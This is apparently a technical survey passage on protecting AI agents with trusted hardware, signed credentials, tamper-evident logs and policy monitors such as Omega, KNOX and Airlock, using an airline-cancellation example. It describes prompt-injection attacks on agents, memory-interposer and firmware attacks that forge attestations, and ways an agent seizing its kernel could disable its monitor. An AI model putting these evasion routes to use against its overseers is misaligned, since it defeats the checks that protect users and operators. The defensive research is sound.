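The reservation system also needs to know which agent sent a request. Checking a full attestation for every call would be cumbersome, so the system can check a signed credential instead. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard for giving short-lived credentials to running programs. An issuing service checks certain properties of the program, then signs a certificate that names it. The reservation system only has to verify the certificate and confirm that the caller holds the matching private key.

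Other credentials record what a person or company has authorized an agent to do. If the agent passes part of its task to another agent, the second agent's credential should never permit more than the first's. Common standards handle one handover well, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard verifies a longer chain. In a survey they cite, only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% used shared keys for them. When agents share a key, the reservation system cannot identify which one cancelled RES123.

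Hardware can tie a credential to one running copy of an agent. Anyone with an agent's weights and settings can start many identical copies, and on an ordinary server the host can also copy the agent's private key. A key that the agent creates inside a TEE stays there, so an issuer can check the attestation and sign a credential for only that key.

A credential identifies the caller but does not show whether a request is right. If a planted note misleads the airline agent, the agent sends the wrong cancellation with a valid credential.

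To investigate such a mistake, the airline needs a reliable record of what the agent did. In a hash-chained log, each entry *e* receives a hash that also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Suppose entry 7 records a booking age of 26 hours, entry 8 records a blocked cancellation, and entry 9 records the agent's reply. If someone later deletes entry 8 or changes 26 to 23, the hashes from that point on no longer match. AMD's launch measurement chains hashes in the same way.

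The chain alone does not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from altering it. That person can change an entry and recompute every later hash, or remove the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The airline can detect this only if it keeps the latest hash somewhere else. A signature on the latest hash also prevents a rewrite if the administrator cannot use the signing key. If the signer runs in a TEE, the TEE's attestation can include the signer's public key, so an investigator knows which program signed the log. Forough and colleagues describe BlockA2A, a system for cooperating agents that anchors its audit logs in a blockchain and uses TEEs to attest the agents' code.

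None of these methods corrects a false entry. If the checker received a booking age of 3 hours for a booking made 26 hours earlier, the log would preserve the wrong number and the approval based on it.

### Cryptography without trusted hardware

Every TEE requires trust in the company that made or operates the hardware. Three cryptographic methods avoid this:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a server calculate with encrypted data. The server never sees the data, and only the customer can decrypt the result.
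- **Multiparty computation** divides the data among several computers, which calculate a result together without any of them seeing all of it.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let a server prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as a model's weights.

Forough and colleagues estimate that the first two need 100 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computation, which is too much for interactive use of large models.

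Proving a model's output has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which would let a customer detect that a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one GPU, according to Solberg's *Sable* (2026). By default, each proof checks only one generated token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

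Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running this model. Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. It also requires a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On a standard text, this version had the same most likely next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a way to prove responses from commercial models without changing how companies run them.

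A confidential GPU gives weaker assurance because it relies on trusting the hardware maker, but it slows a well-configured model by only a few percent. FlashProve and Sable also cover only the model's part of an agent. For RES123, such a proof could show which model proposed the cancellation, but not that the policy checker examined the call or that the reservation system received it unchanged.

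## What hardware isolation does not protect against

If the airline moves the agent loop, the checker and the rule file into a confidential virtual machine and verifies a fresh attestation before every session, the host can no longer change the 24-hour limit to 240. The agent can still cancel RES123 when it should not, even if the hardware works as designed.

### Wrong actions in an intact TEE

The planted note in the reservation record can still mislead the model, because it comes from the genuine reservation system over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit a flaw in the protected software by sending malicious input through a normal channel. Their example is a bug in the operating system kernel, but a model that follows instructions in a document has a similar weakness. The cloud company's monitoring tools are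 also less likely to detect the mistake, because they cannot read the protected memory.

Attestation does not fix the incomplete 24-hour rule either, and a host could keep running the old version after the rule is corrected. If the measurement covers the rule file, the corrected version has a new measurement, but the old version would still pass attestation with any verifier that still accepted the old measurement.

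The reservation system runs outside the TEE. Its certificate shows that a reply came from the right server, and the encrypted connection reveals any change made in transit, but neither shows that the reply is true. If someone has altered the booking time in the database, the checker receives a booking age of 3 hours instead of 26 over a secure connection and allows the cancellation. A second TEE around the database would stop that machine's host from altering the record, but not a clerk who has permission to edit it.

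The host can change the outcome without altering any data if it pauses the virtual machine. Suppose a passenger asks to cancel a 23-hour-old booking and the host pauses the machine for two hours before the check. The checker then reads the correct time and refuses a request it should have allowed.

A launch measurement reveals none of this, because it describes the software before its first instruction runs. Intel TDX and Arm CCA also have registers that software can update after launch. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) explains that software can only extend these registers, so a later program cannot erase an earlier entry. AMD SEV-SNP has no equivalent. Such registers could help the airline detect a program added after launch, but they do not normally record the contents of a passenger's notes or the model's response.

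The launch measurement can also omit inputs that affect startup. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite BadAML, an attack in which a malicious host runs its own code in the kernel of a confidential virtual machine through configuration tables that the measurement does not cover.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

By October 2025, two research groups had published three attacks that work from outside the processor to break the hardware's protection. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and the motherboard.

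The attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. For a key *k*, an address *a* and data *p*, the encrypted value is

c = Eₖ(a, p)

The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value until the key changes. If the checker writes "allow" or "block" at one address, an observer sees one of two encrypted values and can tell when a decision repeats. Intel (2025) acknowledges that, with enough observations, an observer can build a dictionary that links encrypted values to their contents.

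*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to Intel's choice to protect more memory in the server version of SGX. As Intel raised the amount from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, it gave up some of the memory protections in the earlier version for personal computers, including the ability to detect altered or replayed data.

| Attack | Affected platforms | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
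|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server's memory | A key used to sign SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | The ability to read, corrupt and replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host's operating system | On Intel, a key that certifies attestations; on AMD, signing keys from inside a virtual machine |

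Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by the newest attack. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors.

None of the attacks needs an expensive laboratory. The Battering RAM circuit cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. The TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, whereas the estimate for such a setup in earlier research was about $170,000.

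Battering RAM evades a check that AMD had added against BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team. The check runs only at startup, and Battering RAM can start interfering after the server has booted (The Hacker News, 2025). The attestation report still shows the right measurement while the attacker restores old data. In the earlier email example, the attacker could reset the checker's record of its one permitted email to "unused". SEV-SNP's page table stops a hypervisor from doing this, but not someone who controls the memory's wiring.

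TEE.fail undermines Intel attestation more directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's status check reported as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a report for any program, on any processor, without a TEE. A dishonest host could therefore run a modified checker on an ordinary server and still present a report with the expected measurement. A nonce would not prevent this, because the host could sign a new report for each one. If the airline accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, the host could forge them with a key extracted from a single server anywhere.

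The forgery also works on graphics processors. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and their LLM application passed verification while running without any TEE protection. They did not have to break the GPU's own security. An agent's user could see valid reports for both processors while the host read the whole conversation.

On AMD, the team extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, though they did not obtain the attestation key. For the airline, such a key might identify its agent to the reservation system. An attacker who had it could send cancellations in the agent's name without altering the agent or its checker. On Intel, better protection for the attestation key would not have prevented this kind of theft either. Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX, shares one master key among its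 validators, and the researchers reached that key by extracting a private key from a single machine.

### A software-only attack on AMD's root secret

Shen and Qin's own attack does not require opening the server. It affects EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its motherboard firmware, which server-management software can do remotely. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a host with these powers.

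The target is a secret in the chip, the root seed, from which AMD derives the keys that sign attestation reports. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and computes a chain of hashes:

sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives a key based on *s*ᵥ. It can compute the keys of older versions by continuing the hash chain, but not those of newer versions, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore be unable to forge a report from newer firmware.

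The attack has two stages. The first uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the small security processor that signs the reports. AMD responded at the time by raising the firmware's version number. Shen and Qin found that this was enough to counter the first stage by itself, because the attacker obtained only the key for the oldest version. Their second stage extracts the root seed, from which all the other keys are derived. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, even one that AMD has not released.

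AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, calls the first stage a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. Shen and Qin reply that a host can reinstall the older firmware, because the chip's startup code does not block the downgrade and cannot be changed. AMD's statement holds for a server that stays on current firmware, but a hostile host chooses which firmware to install. The bulletin does not mention the root seed. In April, AMD had told the researchers that it saw no need for action on the second stage because that stage depends on the first.

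If the airline distrusts its host, it can no longer rely on a valid report from a Milan processor to show which firmware is running, or even that a TEE is running. Requiring newer firmware does not help, because a forged report can include the newer version number. The airline could use the certificates to identify and reject the whole processor family. Shen and Qin tested one model, the EPYC 7413. They found that firmware for AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors has an additional check that prevents the first stage. Their proposed fixes for the second stage involve changing the chip's design.

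### Side channels

A side channel is indirect evidence of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. A confidential virtual machine shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor, which also controls when the machine is interrupted. The host also carries the machine's network traffic. Even if the host cannot decrypt the messages, their number and timing might reveal whether the airline agent cancelled a booking or only looked one up.

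Some side channels reveal much more. Shen and Qin cite attacks that extracted cryptographic secrets through power readings and performance counters. They also cite CipherSteal, which recovered the input data of neural networks in a TEE from patterns in encrypted memory. CipherSteal relies on the repeating encrypted values described above, but the hypervisor observes them through software.

AMD's newer processors can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which closes that channel if the feature is on. TEE.fail bypassed this feature by observing the memory connection directly. Programmers can also write code whose running time does not depend on secret values, but this is not a complete defense, because the signing code that TEE.fail attacked on AMD was already written this way.

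A side channel lets an attacker observe a program but not change its decisions, so learning a booking's age this way cannot make the checker allow a cancellation. But an attacker who learns the agent's private key can act as the agent elsewhere.

### What the vendors exclude and what they patch

Intel and AMD both place interposer attacks outside their threat models. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel's notice also left its position unchanged. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap.

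Intel's technical paper, from November 2025, sets out what its memory protection offers:

| Protection | Against software attacks | Against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No, or partial with an optional integrity mode |
| Preventing replay of old data | Yes | No |

These limits are hard to fix on existing servers. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can patch the flaw. Intel pointed customers to a memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors for additional protection, but the "partial" and "no" entries in the table apply to that feature too. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot replace the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

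Excluding physical attacks matters most when the cloud operator is the suspected attacker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Physical attacks undo that separation. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP's threat model therefore includes attacks the company could make through software but assumes the company won't tamper with the running machine.

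Vendors exclude physical access from the threats their hardware is meant to stop, and some argue that the new attacks confirm that decision. This is fair as a description of what the hardware can do, but less reassuring to a customer who bought the protection out of distrust in the operator. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) notes that these products come with assurances that data stays safe even if an attacker takes over the server's operating system. That promise covers a remote administrator who cannot enter the data center, but not a cloud company willing to attack its own machines or a technician who can reach them while they run.

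Physical access to the server also matters when an agent's developer makes promises to users. In the Proof-of-Guardrail test, the developer rented a server from Amazon and had no physical access to it. A developer who owned the server could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge a proof that the guardrail ran.

Vendors patch software attacks, and attestation can then show whether a server has the fix. AMD released an update for CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let a local administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. A confidential virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the mitigation is active. Another flaw allowed attackers to run code in the SEV firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in November and December 2025 for EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 processors. Fixes for some embedded versions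 followed in January 2026.

New flaws continue to appear. On June 9, 2026, AMD disclosed one that lets a malicious hypervisor undermine SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory, according to Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A verifier therefore has to keep raising the minimum firmware version it accepts. This works as long as the signing keys are secure, so the theft of a root seed is more damaging than an ordinary firmware bug.

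### Proof of Cloud

An ordinary attestation report does not reveal where a server is, so a machine in a guarded data center and one in an attacker's basement can produce equally valid reports. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a named data center operator. This evidence lets a user reject machines whose owner is unknown, but it does not prevent physical attacks.

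Intel's version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, works like an inventory list:

1. The cloud provider records the processors it owns.
2. It signs a statement that links a server's identifier to the owner's name.
3. The server's hardware includes the same identifier in its attestation reports.
4. The verifier checks the provider's signature and compares the two identifiers.

An attacker's own server would fail the last step because no trusted provider has signed a statement for it.

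Data Center Execution Assurance, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses a second source of evidence. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software the machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own report. The verifier checks that both reports match its nonces and describe the same startup. This is meant to expose an attacker who combines a report from a private server with a TPM report from a real cloud machine.

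When a customer rents a whole physical server, this design can also check the hypervisor, which Intel's design does not do. It needs more cooperation from the provider, which has to give customers access to the TPM. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. It does not yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary runtime registers. Several of the researchers work for Flashbots, which runs blockchain services on TDX and so has a direct interest in the result.

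Both designs require the user to trust the chip maker and the cloud provider. The provider must guard its buildings, keep an accurate inventory and sign only true statements. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is justified because a provider that used physical access to attack a customer would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain. This argument is plausible for a large cloud company handling an airline's bookings, but less certain if a government orders the company to cooperate or an employee acts alone.

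The evidence can also go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could remove an approved server from its data center, and the server would continue to pass until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft of the format, makes endorsements last five years by default. It recommends shorter periods but has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. If a server changes owner, the operator should reset it, which gives it a new identifier.

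Intel's scheme had no public deployment date when *Mind the Gap*, a longer Flashbots article on the same subject, described it. Some providers already offer partial evidence of location in their own formats. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

Proof of Cloud could show the airline that its checker runs on a machine registered to the cloud company it pays. This would guard against a reseller who secretly used a server at home. It would not help if the airline suspects the cloud company itself, because the proof only confirms that the company owns the machine.

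## Designs that run the policy check inside protected hardware

Two recent systems, Omega and KNOX, combine the two kinds of protection by running the policy checker inside a confidential virtual machine. Omega is for cloud companies that run agents for many customers, who may not trust one another or the company. KNOX is for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release without receiving the developer's model.

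### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Omega, the system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP processor, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU for the language model. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be the simplest design, but each machine took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them per server.

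When programs share a machine, the hardware keeps the host out but does not automatically separate the programs from each other. Omega separates them with privilege levels. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP has four, from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. The table that records the owner of each memory page also records which levels may read, write or execute it, and the processor checks these permissions on every access. Code can grant permissions to less powerful levels but cannot raise its own. An attacker who controls an operating system at level 2 therefore cannot read a page reserved for level 0.

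| Level | Software in Omega | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the other software at startup and sets memory permissions |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Run the agents, check their messages, keep the log and control the network, storage and GPU |
| 2 | Agents and the model service | Do the work, each in its own area of memory |

An agent at level 2 has no direct access to the network or a disk, so it can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator. A request to cancel RES123 would pass through these steps:

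1. The agent hands the orchestrator a message for the reservation tool.
2. The orchestrator reads the destination, the function and the arguments from the message.
3. A policy engine compares them with the rules.
4. If the rules allow the call, the platform sends the message. Otherwise, the agent receives an error and can try something else.
5. The orchestrator records the message and the decision.

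Messages between agents take the same route. For a shopping agent that may buy one item, a rule in simplified form would be:

endpoint = shop ∧ function = buy_item ∧ calls(buy_item) ≤ 1

Omega allows a tool only if a rule permits it. The agent's provider writes the rules and leaves blanks for the user to fill in, such as a list of approved email addresses. A rule can also require the user's confirmation. A compiler then translates the rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine.

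The shopping rule printed in the paper misspells the tool's name as "but_item" in its last condition. A checker enforcing the rule as printed would count calls to a nonexistent tool, so the limit would never apply. Repeated purchases fell to zero in the team's test, so the policy they ran probably did not contain the typo.

Omega's language also cannot reliably express the airline's 24-hour rule. Its rules can refer to the current message, the number of earlier calls and the user's confirmation, but not to the results of earlier calls. The message that cancels RES123 contains only the reservation number. The agent could add the booking's age as an argument, but a misled agent could add the wrong age. Asking the user to confirm would not help, because the user is the passenger who wants the cancellation.

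### A log and an attestation for each result

Omega encrypts each log entry before it leaves the protected memory and numbers it with a trusted counter that only goes up, so the host can't restore an old copy of the log without being detected. The user receives the relevant part of the log with each result.

The user also needs evidence of which software produced the result. Measuring everything for every request would be slow, since Omega needs 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Bodea and colleagues therefore designed "differential attestation", which measures the fixed parts once and then adds only what has changed:

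1. **At startup**, the processor measures the trusted monitor. The monitor then measures the rest of the platform and continues only if the hashes match its reference values. It keeps these hashes in a software version of a TPM, which makes up for the runtime registers that SEV-SNP lacks.
2. **At first contact**, the user sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that covers the nonce, the GPU's own attestation and a public key, which the user and Omega then use to set up encryption.
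3. **When an agent first runs**, Omega measures its code, its model and the provider's policy, and stores the hashes.
4. **For each request**, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these hashes with the stored ones and a new nonce.

The last step adds about 200 milliseconds. The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of cryptographic protocols or finds attacks on them. They proved that if a report passes verification, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the requested agent, model and policy. The proof covers an attacker who can read, change or drop every network message. It assumes that the processor and GPU attestations are sound, so it does not cover an attacker with a stolen attestation key.

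### What Omega's tests measured

The attack test had five scenarios with 20 user prompts each, and the team ran it ten times with the model GPT OSS 120B. They placed a malicious instruction in the model's context and used simulated tools that reported whether a harmful request reached them.

| Attack | Success without the policy | Success with the policy | What the rule required |
|---|---|---|---|
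| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% | Approved files or recipients |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% | A limited number of calls |
| Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | Approved files |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | Explicit permission for the tool |
| Change the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses | The user's confirmation |

Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and a matching rule for each, so the zeros show that the engine enforces suitable rules, but not how often a real provider would write them. The zero in the last row also depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

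The test left out some attacks that Omega is supposed to prevent by design, such as malicious instructions in a tool's description. Omega defends against these by attesting the tool, which would reveal a later change to it. But if the tool's author put the instructions in the original version, the measurement would be valid, and someone would still have to notice the problem before approving the tool.

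Blocking the attacks only partly restored the agents' usefulness. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, but for only 71.2% with the malicious instruction in its context. Enforcing the policy raised the second figure to 81%, because the error message gave the model a chance to correct its mistake. The smallest of the three models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made the correct call for 76% of prompts in normal use, 18.3% under attack, and 27.3% under attack with the policy enforced.

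A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Omega took 5–20% less time per turn than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. On average, it took 7% more time than ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than containers. These times exclude the measurements for attestation. Omega started a new agent in about a tenth of a second, and its agents used less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential machines.

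The prototype did not yet have the privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues instead estimated how much the levels would slow a task. Switching to a more powerful level and back takes about 0.01 milliseconds, which would add at most 0.03% to the task's running time. The estimate makes a large slowdown unlikely, but nobody has yet tested whether the levels would keep a hostile agent away from the orchestrator.

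### KNOX: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies test AI systems under supervision before release. The law does not specify how to build one. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes running the agent in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Regulators receive a signed record of what the agent did, while the developer's model stays inside the protected hardware.

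KNOX divides the agent's work between two models. The planner reads only the user's prompt and lists the tool calls the task should need. The executor reads files, websites and tool results as it carries out the plan. Text planted in those sources can mislead the executor, but it can't change the plan because the planner has already written it.

The planner's output becomes a policy manifest with four kinds of checks:

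- **Plan:** Each action must match the next expected call in its tool, arguments and position.
- **System calls:** The executor and its tools may use only the system calls, file paths and resources that the planned tools need.
- **Regulation:** A language model judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health data.
- **Stopping:** The run ends at a time or resource limit, or when the user stops it.

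For the plan check, let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be the expected calls and *j* the current position. The monitor allows a proposed action α only if

H(α) = H(eⱼ)

where H is a hash function. It then moves on to position *j* + 1.

For the system-call check, KNOX combines the needs of all the tools in the plan into one set of limits, which the Linux kernel enforces with filters like those in Sandlock. If no planned tool needs a shell or the network, the kernel blocks any attempt to start another program or open a connection. These limits also apply to what a tool does once it is running, which the monitor does not observe.

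For the regulation check, the monitor describes each disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead and the other four elements stayed the same, a different part of HIPAA would apply and the judge should reach a different result.

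### One allowed and one blocked action

Duddu and colleagues give an example manifest with two expected calls. The agent first summarizes `report.csv` with a shell command, then emails the company's auditor. The file could contain planted instructions to email an outsider instead.

| Proposed action | Monitor's decision | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize `report.csv` | Allow, because it matches the first expected call | The call, the passed checks and the tool's output |
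| Email the outsider | Block, because the recipient differs from the second expected call | The call, the failed check and the refusal |

The monitor is still waiting for the second expected call, so the executor can then propose emailing the auditor. Because this email discloses data, the judge also examines it before the monitor releases it.

The example manifest fixes the email's recipient but not its text, which the planner could not have written before seeing the report. Exact matching works well for arguments that the user's prompt determines, such as an address, but poorly for those that depend on what the agent finds.

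The system-call check has a gap in this example too. KNOX creates one set of permissions for the whole prompt. Because the email needs the network, the shell command is also allowed to use it, and the system-call filter cannot distinguish between destinations. If the command started a hostile program, that program might be able to send the report out without proposing a tool call.

The plan check would not enforce the airline's 24-hour rule either, because KNOX's plans are fixed lists of calls. Suppose the plan for RES123 is to look up the reservation and then cancel it. If the booking is 26 hours old, the cancellation still matches the plan, so the monitor allows it. If the plan leaves out the cancellation, the monitor blocks it even when the booking is 3 hours old and the request is valid. Soteria's plans can make the cancellation depend on the booking's age.

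### One signature for the whole run

KNOX records every proposed action, check and result in a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, seqᵢ, mᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*'s content, and seqᵢ is the entry's sequence number. When several agents work in parallel, the record has branches, so KNOX also computes a hash *s* of the record's structure. At the end of the run, the processor signs the last chain value and *s* in one attestation.

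A regulator recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed values to see whether the developer deleted a blocked attempt or left out a whole agent. The regulator also checks that the recorded models have the expected hashes and that every allowed call matches the manifest. If the run stopped before the processor signed the record, the regulator can only check the record for consistency and treat it as unfinished.

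Several regulators can do this independently, without access to the model. They can also use the share of blocked actions as a measure of how often the agent strays, and refuse approval if it is too high.

### What KNOX's tests measured

Duddu and colleagues built 400 test cases, or "flows", from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. InjecAgent describes 333 tools in 40 groups, such as Gmail, Slack and a command terminal. For each tool, they wrote a function that returned a placeholder answer. They tested three open models as executors, in 13 arrangements of tasks and agents.

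The plan check blocked every attempted deviation and allowed every matching action. A hash comparison should do this, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. The tools returned placeholder answers, so the tests could not show how often a real result would give an agent a good reason to change its plan.

The system-call check also made no errors on the flows. A separate set of 100 deviations included system calls from inside a running tool, which the monitor does not mediate. The monitor alone stopped 74% of the set, including every deviation that passed through it but only 48% of the unmediated ones. With the kernel's limits added, KNOX stopped all 100, which supports using a monitor and a sandbox together.

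The judge of legal compliance was less reliable. It was the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout, but its results varied with the executor:

| Executor | Forbidden disclosures blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five forbidden disclosures got through. The test had only 75 permitted and 75 forbidden flows, and Duddu and colleagues scored only those in which the executor tried to send the data. The judge can also classify the regulation as not applicable, in which case the monitor lets the action proceed and a person has to review it.

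KNOX's own checks, hashes and signatures added less than 1% to the time the models needed, and at most 0.42% with all four checks on. One hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds regardless of the record's length, while a signature with a key held in the protected memory took about 0.1 milliseconds. The percentages exclude the judge's reasoning time, because the team counted only steps that do not run a model. They also exclude the overhead of running the models inside a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues estimated at under 7% from earlier benchmarks.

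### How a policy becomes part of an attestation

Because a launch measurement may not cover the rule file, the signed evidence has to identify the policy as well. Developers can do this in several ways:

| Method | Effect of changing the limit from 24 hours to 240 |
|---|---|
| Include the policy in the software measured at launch | The launch measurement changes |
| Put a hash of the policy in the data that the processor signs | The signed hash changes |
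| Sign the policy with a key that exists only inside the attested machine | The old signature no longer fits the policy |

Including the policy at launch is simple, but every change to a rule then requires a restart and a new expected measurement. A signed hash suits policies that differ from one request to the next. In simplified form, Omega's evidence for a request with nonce *n* covers

d = H(n, agent, model, policy, input, result)

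A user who knows the policy can therefore confirm that Omega applied exactly those rules to this request.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes the protected-key method for organizations that want to compute on shared data but distrust one another. Software inside the VM generates the key and uses it to sign a manifest of permissions. An attestation links the key to the measured software, so a signature from a modified system fails verification.

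KNOX also attests how the policy was produced. Its evidence covers the user's prompt, the available tools, the planner's weights and the resulting manifest, so a developer cannot substitute a more permissive manifest without detection after the planner has finished. If the planner itself wrote a bad plan, that plan would still be attested as genuine.

A verifier also needs the policy's text, because it can't tell from a hash what the rules allow. *TrustMee* (2026) identifies this problem in Trustee, an existing attestation service whose final check receives only the hash of a container's policy. TrustMee adds a component that reads the policy and reports the policy's main claims and whether it follows an approved template. Anyone who relies on the attestation can then set requirements for what the rules contain.

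An airline might attest an agent when it connects and then tighten the cancellation rule an hour later. A system that attests only at connection could continue to accept calls under the old rule. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) puts a gate in front of a remote tool to check the agent's authorization at every call, including its expiry date and the version of the policy it refers to.

### What the two designs leave open

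In KNOX, the planner, the executor and the monitor all run in the same virtual machine. The hardware protects them from the host, but the machine's own Linux kernel has to protect the monitor from the executor. If a hostile program took over that kernel, it could switch off the system-call filters and tamper with the monitor. Duddu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only manipulate the outside sources the agent reads.

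Omega's privilege levels would make such a takeover harder, because an agent that broke out of its own area of memory would still be at level 2, below the orchestrator. But the orchestrator shares level 1 with the Linux-based agent platform, so a serious flaw in that platform could expose the policy check.

A newer design gives the monitor its own confidential virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor in the agent's machine remains exposed if the agent takes over that machine. The agent's machine can therefore reach files and the network only through the monitor's machine, and trusted firmware enforces this even if the agent controls its own kernel. The policies and the log are tied to the monitor's attestation. On a development board that imitates Arm CCA in software, tasks took about 7% longer on average than when the monitor and agent shared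 one machine. Airlock's file and network rules do not check whether a permitted action makes sense, so a misled agent could still cancel the wrong booking.

Omega also assumes that a component will keep behaving as measured after it passes validation. If an attacker later took over the airline's reservation tool, Omega's rules would still allow messages to it.

KNOX has a similar gap in its evidence about the kernel filters. The hardware attestation covers the virtual machine's launch, but KNOX installs the filters later, for each prompt. The signed manifest shows which system calls the filters should allow, but the attestation does not directly confirm that KNOX installed them. Duddu and colleagues suggest recording the active filters in one of TDX's runtime registers, but they have not yet done this.

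Because the monitor requires an exact match with the plan, it blocks even harmless changes by the executor, such as trying another source when a website is down. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a regulatory sandbox is for observing an agent, and blocked attempts are useful evidence. A company with paying customers would have more reason to object, since each blocked attempt could leave a task unfinished.

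Both designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that KNOX's guarantees would hold against memory interposers only once manufacturers build defenses against them. Until then, a regulator would need to keep the sandbox where the developer can't physically reach it, such as in the regulator's own data center or with an independent cloud company.

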